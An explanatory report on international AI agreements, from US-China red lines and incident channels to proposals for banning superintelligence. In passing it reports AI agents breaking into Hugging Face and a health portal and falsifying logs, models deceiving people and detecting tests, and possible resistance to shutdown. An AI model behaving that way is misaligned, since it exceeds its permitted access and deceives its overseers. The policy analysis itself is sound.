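# From narrow AI red lines to limits on superintelligence: the sequence and scope of international agreements

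## Red lines, superintelligence and what states have agreed by December 2026

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments between governments about how they, their armed forces and their companies may build or use the technology. The few that exist are recent and narrow. The United States and China have declared that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to set up a line to notify each other of serious AI incidents. The United Nations has begun a series of talks for all its members. Many researchers and some company leaders and politicians want far more, up to a worldwide ban on building AI that outperforms people at everything.

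Advocates of international limits on AI disagree about how to reach them. Some would start with a few prohibitions that almost everyone accepts and widen them later. Others would negotiate a broad treaty straight away, and a third group wants a quick, imperfect deal that allows time to negotiate a better one. Sceptics of all these plans would prefer dialogue and deterrence to binding limits.

### The terms of the debate

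A *red line* is a specific use, behaviour or capability of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. For example, a rule could forbid any AI system from ordering a nuclear strike, regardless of how it performs on tests. A duty to test a model before release is ordinary regulation, because the developer may go ahead if the model passes. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal by scientists and former political leaders, calls on governments to agree on red lines.

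*Superintelligence*, or ASI, means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and some of the people who might are openly uneasy about it. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". The US broadcaster VOA reported that Wang found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over systems a thousand times smarter than people.

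President Donald Trump dislikes the name "AI", and since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean artificial intelligence in general, including the chatbots already in everyday use. The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that the White House announced that month is therefore a dialogue about AI. The Chinese government calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, and neither mentions limits on ASI. The US term is still easily confused with superintelligence, and a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gave the subject of the talks as "superintelligence", in one word.

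*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A *compute threshold* is an amount above which an authority monitors or bans a training run. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ operations, above which a general-purpose model is subject to extra duties. A *capability threshold* is a measured level of ability, say at finding and exploiting software flaws, that triggers a duty, a review or a ban. Regulators can estimate compute before a training run begins, but evaluators can't measure an ability until the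 model exists.

*Verification* is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. An agreement can be legally binding without it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, binds its members in law but has no inspectors. A *confidence-building measure* is neither binding nor verified. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes such measures as voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of avoiding accidental escalation. The classic example is a hotline, which does not limit what either side can build.

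### A ladder of scope

*Scope* means what an agreement covers, and proposals differ so widely in it that it helps to set them on a ladder.

| Rung | What the agreement would limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | What people do with AI | No AI system may take the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Banned model behaviours | What a system does, whoever runs it | No system may copy itself onto other computers without permission |
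| Capability thresholds | How able a model may become before something has to happen | States meet when a model passes an agreed level of hacking skill |
| Compute caps | How much arithmetic may go into training | No training run above 10²⁶ operations |
| Research limits | What people and AI systems may work on | No handing over of AI research to AI systems |
| Full prohibition on superintelligence | The goal itself | No one may build ASI or try to |

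Limits on more advanced AI apply at an earlier stage, moving from the use of a system back to the research that might one day produce it. They also apply to different people. Generals would have to obey a ban on strikes ordered by machines, while a compute cap applies to the companies that can afford enormous training runs, and a research limit could extend to university departments.

The order is rough, though. A compute cap above anything that companies plan to train would not constrain anyone, while a strict ban on a behaviour could be very demanding, because developers cannot yet prove that a model will never do a given thing. The rungs also depend on one another. A government that wanted to prohibit ASI could not realistically wait to inspect the finished system, so it would probably enforce the ban through compute caps and research limits.

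Limits on artificial superintelligence (ASI) have advocates in politics as well as in research. Researchers have drafted a treaty on ASI, and in late November US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Governments are far from agreeing to such limits. Much of what they have done since 2024 consists of exchanging views, commissioning scientific reports and setting up phone lines, none of which limits anything.

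### The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed on the narrowest red line first. According to a meeting summary the White House published on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is not part of a treaty, so it does not legally bind either state, and it includes no means of verification.

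The 2024 sentence is also narrower than it may sound, because it concerns only the decision to use a weapon. Lonergan lists other military uses of AI, including sifting intelligence, recommending targets and supporting commanders' decisions. A system that does any of these could shape a president's choice without making it. Under the sentence's terms, a leader with ten minutes to act on a machine's warning of incoming missiles is still in control. China's government had raised this wider problem earlier, warning of "strategic miscalculation" and of conflicts escalating in a 2021 position paper on military AI.

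The two rivals were probably able to agree on the statement because neither had to give up anything it wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they could agree on a limit that required such a sacrifice.

### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership but the least power to impose limits. Its General Assembly created two bodies in 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it with companies, researchers and civil society. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A second will follow in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a report for the UN's news service. Neither body can impose rules on states, so there is no compliance to verify yet.

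In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", and that the technology was advancing faster than governments could adapt. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told delegates in Geneva that tests had shown leading models deceiving people and recognising when they were being tested. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently once the test is over, which matters for any agreement that relies on testing.

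At the Geneva meeting, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed something more concrete, an AI Child Safety Pledge, and asked nations to adopt it. Under the pledge, no company would let its AI generate sexual images of children, and a system that detected signs of distress in a child would have to stop and connect the child to a human. These are banned model behaviours, one rung above the nuclear statement on the ladder.

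### The Hugging Face incident and the Call for Control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and that they falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia's government later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also breached a health data portal.

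According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, the UN panel held that the Hugging Face breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. The breach also gave politicians an example to cite. On 21 September 2026, at UN headquarters in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a statement on "frontier" models, the most capable ones of their day. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatures at launch. Its signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

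The 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most lead European governments, including those of Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, but they also include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and France did not sign at launch. Stubb and Støre left the statement open for leaders of other countries to endorse.

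They asked companies to publish safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

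That last phrase puts the Call on the third rung, higher than anything Washington and Beijing have endorsed together. But the Call uses the word "explore", and crossing a threshold would trigger only a meeting. The signatories did not propose stopping development at that point or specify what level of ability would trigger the meeting. Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day, along with a new brief from the scientific panel on losing human control of AI, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). The Call is not binding. It matters mostly because of who was willing to endorse the word "verification", and the two governments whose companies would have the most to open to inspectors were not among them.

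### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

That same week, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met for about eight hours in New York. The Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that touch on national security. China's commerce ministry counts this as the first session of the AI dialogue. It took place as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so AI shared the agenda with tariff cuts and plans for an investment council.

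The summit produced the dialogue, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House published both on the night of 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government added in its own account that AI "must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, extended to AI as a whole and therefore vaguer.

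Only the United States and China take part. Lonergan judges that neither measure limits what either country may develop or includes enforcement or verification, so both are confidence-building measures and fall below the first rung. Trump had made clear before the summit that he wanted no more than this, writing that he would like to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

Such a channel could still be worth having. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the problem it might solve. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A quick and believable message might prevent retaliation.

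Whether the message would arrive depended on details that the two governments had not settled in public. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what notice each side would owe the other. The Tribune's piece argues that the comparison with the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 fails on this point, because both of those governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

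Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but might well fall short of Chan's.

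Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have obvious reasons to report accidents and unexpected behaviour quickly and to keep quiet about attacks.

As far as outsiders could tell, the channel was still only a plan in mid-November. On 10 November Bessent described a programme for the dialogue: exchanges of good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and a direct line for serious incidents. In his prepared remarks he did not say whether the line was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

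### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit for military AI, but no written statement released after the talks includes it. If they did agree, the limit would extend the 2024 red line from nuclear weapons to warfare in general, which would be a large step, though still at the level of narrow red lines.

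The only wording therefore comes from Bessent, who gave more than one version. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he also describes an understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not, if one target is not a major operation. "Involved" is vague in both, since an officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations an hour is involved in all of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supported the idea when speaking to VOA but warned that unless the limits are clear, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine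 recommends.

China's published account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent's account may still be accurate, but Beijing has not publicly committed itself to what he described and could later deny it with little consequence. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed.

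Trump gave a third description of the meeting. At the White House on 20 November, he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that the two leaders would set up "joint guardrails". This was a change of tone for a president who had opposed regulating AI, arguing that it would slow American companies. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details or timetable. Only days earlier, at the summit, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are to be a private arrangement between two governments, and Trump did use the phrase "the two of us" when describing them.

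Judging by press accounts, the summit's most formal document did not cover AI either. In a joint declaration issued in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies and immunity for state officials among the declaration's other subjects, and mentions AI only as a topic Trump had discussed separately with Xi.

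The dialogue between officials was also due to hold its next session in November, and some observers had expected it to coincide with the Shenzhen summit. Two days after the leaders met, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue takes the stage") that the two sides had confirmed a date of 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on what the talks should take up next, still described the session as due that month. In early December it was still unclear whether the teams had met on the 27th and, if so, what they had agreed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within weeks, at the G20 summit in Florida.

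## The case for agreeing on narrow red lines first

Almost everything the United States and China have agreed on about AI is narrow, and supporters of red lines think narrow agreements are the right place to begin. Both governments want to lead in the technology and distrust any measure that might slow them down. But a government can compete for that lead and still have no use for a system that launches missiles by itself or teaches a stranger to make a virus. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), as saying that countries that still disagree about what AI is for "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

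The idea has supporters in China too. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries can compete openly and still cooperate on selected issues, and that each needs to recognise the other's red lines on national security.

Supporters of narrow red lines argue that rivals might sign them out of a shared fear of disaster, and that more ambitious agreements could then build on them. To ban an AI system from copying itself, for example, negotiators have to define copying, and somebody has to test for it. Governments can later use those definitions and testers for a broader agreement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, describes red lines as groundwork for common standards, incident reporting and emergency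 planning. The Future Society, a policy non-profit, brought together 76 experts in London in December 2025. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records wide agreement among them that lasting enforcement can only come once red lines and some basic commitments are in place.

The strength of this argument depends on which red lines come first, because some would carry over to limits on superintelligence more than others. A definition of self-improvement would help a good deal when an inspector is trying to work out whether a company is building superintelligence, while a definition of human control over a missile launch would be of little use.

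### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to get such a list agreed is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which CeSIA started with The Future Society and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They presented it on the opening day of the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, according to the launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*. More than 200 people signed at the start, and the number of prominent signatories has since passed 300. They include former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, several senior Chinese scientists, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

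The signatories asked governments to have an agreement in operation by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but did not say what the lines should be. Segerie later told a critic on the online forum LessWrong that naming a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and Segerie thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The organisers instead put examples on the campaign's website and said there that they did not endorse any particular one.

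Red lines may be harder to agree on than the risks they address. The organisers of a series of workshops on red lines report that the same six areas of risk, from help with biological weapons to the safety of children, came up independently at every workshop they held in six months. This is real agreement, though mostly among people who had chosen to attend. But people who all fear AI-assisted bioweapons can still disagree about whether a model that explains a laboratory technique has crossed the line, and whether a prohibition works depends on how such questions are answered.

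The critic complained that the examples had no clear trigger, which made them hard to tell from ordinary calls for regulation. Segerie answered that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a limit on the chance of catastrophe they will tolerate, say one in 10,000 a year. The limit could be ten times higher or lower, as long as there is one. Diplomats could write the prohibition for AI in general terms and leave a technical body to set and update the measurements. The comparison is fair up to a point, but aviation regulators have decades of data on failures, and nobody can yet calculate the chance that a given model will escape its developers' control.

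Under the organisers' plan, any treaty would include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body set up by the member states. For the technical checks, they suggest a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations. The treaty would therefore be narrow only in what it forbids. The system for verifying and enforcing it would be about as large as a much broader treaty needs, which supports the argument that it would lay the groundwork for broader limits but weakens the idea that it is a modest first step.

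### The route to the end of 2026

The organisers also outlined a diplomatic route. A group of willing countries would promote the idea in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. The UN's scientific panel would publish a brief on red lines clear enough to verify. States could endorse a first set at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, and the UN Global Dialogue could define a fuller set in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. Even if every step had worked, countries would only have begun treaty talks by the end of 2026, well short of the working agreement the call sought.

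The steps mostly produced discussion. The campaign's account of the Indian summit mentions a workshop in Delhi but no endorsement by states. Global Partners Digital, which supports red lines, came away from the summit warning that AI governance was drifting into a "void", according to its *Drawing the Line* (2026). In Geneva, António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute. Delegations from 163 countries attended. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the summary's main themes as unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation, and mentions no list of prohibitions.

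Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* may help to explain this. It reports that in the consultations before Geneva, most groups of participants ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first. Many of the states whose UN votes a red line would need seem more worried about going without AI than about losing control of it.

The scientific panel's September brief was about losing human control of AI, not about a set of verifiable prohibitions. The same month, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). The leaders behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models came closest to being a coalition of the willing, but they asked for no prohibitions.

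Transformer had predicted at the launch that American opposition would be the main obstacle, and it was a large one. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology in a speech there. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neither man ruled out every specific prohibition. Segerie had noted a year earlier that Trump offered the UN an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, even while his government was rejecting centralised governance of AI.

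States will miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That moves the target to late 2027. It also lowers the target, because he asked for a "principles-based" framework with independent oversight, which need not prohibit anything. The summit's call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The last date on the campaigners' calendar for 2026 is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

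Some advocates of red lines had already turned to more modest measures. The Future Society reports broad agreement among its experts that working through existing coalitions and laws was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. Governments could, for instance, write red lines into their purchasing rules or adapt a model law. These measures are easier to start, but they give up much of what made red lines attractive, because a French purchasing rule does nothing to reassure the United States about China's conduct.

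### Three lists of red lines

The Global Call's examples draw on an older list, the five red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell began the series in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI.

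Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have proposed something closer to classical arms control. Both took part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, and they published their proposals shortly before the September 2026 summit in Washington. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, describes the scenario they have in mind, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the targeted government has minutes to decide whether its rival attacked. Sisson argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems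 on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

| List | Limits on what people do with AI | Limits on what a system does or can do |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (examples) | Delegating nuclear launch decisions; killing without human control; mass surveillance and social scoring; passing AI off as human; sexual images of children and manipulation of minors; mass manipulation by superhuman persuasion | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure; help with weapons of mass destruction; self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation; systems that people cannot shut down immediately |
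| IDAIS, Beijing | None | Copying or improving itself without human approval and assistance; seeking power; help with weapons of mass destruction; autonomous cyberattacks that do serious harm; deceiving designers or regulators about any of these |
| Sisson and Jiang | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons; letting AI start attacks on nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure | None directly |

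A government can keep to a limit on use by giving the right orders, but a limit on what a system does depends on the developer, who has to build the system to stay within that limit even when a user tells it not to. The distinction is not always clear. The Global Call lists the release of dangerous hacking agents under AI behaviour, although people release them. Sisson's worry is partly about systems that malfunction or exceed their instructions, which a rule about who may authorise an attack cannot prevent.

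Red lines also differ in whether they ban an act or the ability to perform it. The scientists in Beijing wrote that no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval. A model that could copy itself but never had would break that rule but satisfy a ban on the act. The stricter wording is probably easier to test, since evaluators can ask a model to try.

So far the United States and China have only agreed on limits in the first column of prohibitions. These include the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons and whatever Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about military decisions. Wording is a problem even for these limits. Jiang asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy, and Scott Bessent's differing accounts of Shenzhen suggest the request was sensible. Neither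 government has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals.

Jiang also wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts that the existing military crisis line is useful because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a stray balloon in February 2023. Their refusal is a small piece of evidence against the hope that governments will get into the habit of using a channel once it is set up.

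The International Dialogues still treat their red lines as the start of a sequence. Under their Venice statement of September 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would demonstrate to their own authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as the Beijing ones. The statement proposes an international body as a first means of coordination, and adds that states "will need to go further" in the long run. The London statement of 2026 concentrates on cyberattacks and biological misuse. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists warn that people with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and they present this as an early sign of later problems, including loss of control. The change of focus fits the strategy if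 cooperation against hackers gets governments used to testing models together, though it could also be read as a retreat to easier subjects.

### How a ban on self-improvement could stop superintelligence

Self-improvement is where a narrow red line and a limit on superintelligence come closest to meeting. The bridging argument goes like this:

1. Governments forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves without human approval. Rivals can accept this, because none of them gains from losing control of its own systems.
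2. A likely route to ASI runs through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.
3. If people have to approve and take part in each round, the loop can't run away from them. Capabilities may still grow, but at a pace that people can follow and interrupt.
4. Enforcing the rule means seeing inside the leading companies, through registered training runs and tests of new models. A treaty on ASI would need the same access.

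The second step has support beyond the campaign. The London experts described a "capability explosion" from automated research as an unacceptable risk that could lead to ASI, according to The Future Society. In China, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI, warned in July 2025 that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported his warning in its *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. The warning doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it suggests that the subject is not taboo in Beijing.

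The third step is weaker, partly because the usual formula combines self-replication with self-improvement. Replication is fairly easy to define, because a model's files either turn up on another machine or they don't. The World Economic Forum (2025) included a plain ban on it in a list of possible behavioural red lines, on the grounds that it undermines human control. But copying a model does not make it cleverer, so banning copying would not stop superintelligence. Improvement could lead to ASI, but it is a matter of degree and so harder to define. The London experts noted that companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would be contentious both technically and politically.

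Small differences in wording greatly affect what a red line prohibits. The Global Call's example forbids significant self-improvement "without explicit human authorization", and on a loose reading a company could authorise a year of automated research with one signature. The Beijing scientists' wording is much harder to get around because it requires human "approval and assistance" and also covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. One ban that the London experts discussed would cover systems that update their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in real time, but it could miss AI agents that train a separate successor.

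The burden of proof could matter even more than the wording. The Beijing statement and the OECD post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* both place it on developers. According to the post, developers of current large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line, so they would have to redesign them. Under that standard, a ban on one behaviour would keep today's most advanced models off the market and block the route to ASI, along with much else. If governments required only ordinary testing, far more of them might sign, but the ban would restrict far less. Most of the features that would let this red line stop superintelligence would also make it hard to agree on.

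### Why the examples leave out superintelligence

Soon after the launch, a LessWrong reader asked why the campaign's examples left out ASI, which the reader thought was surely the most important red line of all. The reader argued that bans on weapons use or self-replication might not constrain a system that surpassed people as people surpass animals, and worried that avoiding the subject would make it look unserious.

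Segerie replied that a line was also needed on the precursors of such a system, "and this is why we have a red line on self-improvement". This is right about timing, because no rule can restrain a system that is already out of control. A prohibition has to take effect while the people building the system are still in charge. On this view, the red line on self-improvement would prevent anyone from building an ASI, so the other bans would not have to restrain one.

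The reader was not satisfied, because AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models. If the ban covered only fully autonomous research, a company could comply by having a person approve whatever the AI suggested, which would not slow the research much. A stricter ban would require measuring how autonomous a company's research is, and even with a good measure it might only delay ASI. The reader wondered about limiting dangerous capabilities themselves, such as the ability to run a small business over a long period.

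Segerie conceded part of this in the later argument with the other critic. Segerie wrote that ASI is a blurry concept and that there is a substantial chance companies will reach it gradually, so governments have to create a threshold even where no natural one exists. That is a good reason to have some limit, but it does not show that a limit on self-improvement would be enough.

Another of the campaign's examples, a ban on developing any system that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it, may cover more than the reply suggests. Many who fear ASI expect it to be able to resist being switched off. If they are right, the ban would already forbid ASI without mentioning it. Governments that disagree about the danger could all sign such a ban, but they would discover the extent of their disagreement when someone tried to enforce it.

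The organisers wrote under the *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates* that they had also left out the word "extinction", because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They referred instead to losing "meaningful human control", which comes before most of the worst outcomes and which policymakers find more concrete. Similar caution may explain why ASI is not among the examples, although the call does warn that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities".

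Segerie described the call as a first step and suggested some "more aggressive" lines for the next step. One would forbid the release of any system that an international panel of experts judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. Another, taken from a letter that Segerie attributes to the Vatican, would forbid the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This second line is no longer narrow, and it is very close to the rule that advocates of a superintelligence treaty want governments to negotiate now.

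## The case for a treaty that prohibits superintelligence

Other campaigners want governments to begin with the rule that Segerie saved for later. Their best-known appeal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it.

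The signatories want the prohibition to remain in place until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and public support, so even an ASI that every scientist trusted would still be illegal if people did not want one. They did not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or which countries' publics would have to agree.

The statement has drawn more than 70,000 signatures. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists early signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute also commissioned a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its president at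 the time, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported today's unregulated development, and many of those he counted may have wanted only ordinary regulation.

Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if scientists are likely to agree soon that ASI can be built safely, but the proposal is a ban for a company that plans to build ASI within a few years.

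### Why a ban on uses would miss the main danger

Supporters of a treaty on ASI think that rules about how people use AI would not cover the most important case, an ASI that acts without a human user. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that international security depends on humans controlling the most dangerous weapons, whereas an ASI would pursue its own objectives.

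Miotti complained that the US government was still treating advanced models as cyberweapons. After Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models and later used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models. Such measures affect who can get a weapon, but they would do little about a system that its own developer could not control.

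If nobody can control an ASI, it doesn't matter much who builds it. An American nuclear weapon mainly threatens America's enemies, but an American ASI that escaped control would threaten Americans too. Rivals would therefore share an interest in stopping it, which is why supporters of a prohibition think a sweeping treaty between the United States and China is possible. But the two governments would share that interest only if both believed in the danger, because a government that expected to control its own ASI would think it was worth racing to build.

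The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, makes the most developed argument that superintelligence is dangerous and that a treaty should address the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's behaviour emerges from training, not from instructions that developers write line by line. Nobody can reliably read a goal from the model's weights or set one by hand. Despite developers' efforts, current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks.

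This is good evidence that developers can't fully control today's models. It is weaker evidence about systems far more capable than people, and Scher and colleagues don't claim to settle that question. They argue that a modest risk is enough to justify a prohibition. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows how common the worry is among specialists, though not whether they are right. MIRI itself thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building ASI with present methods.

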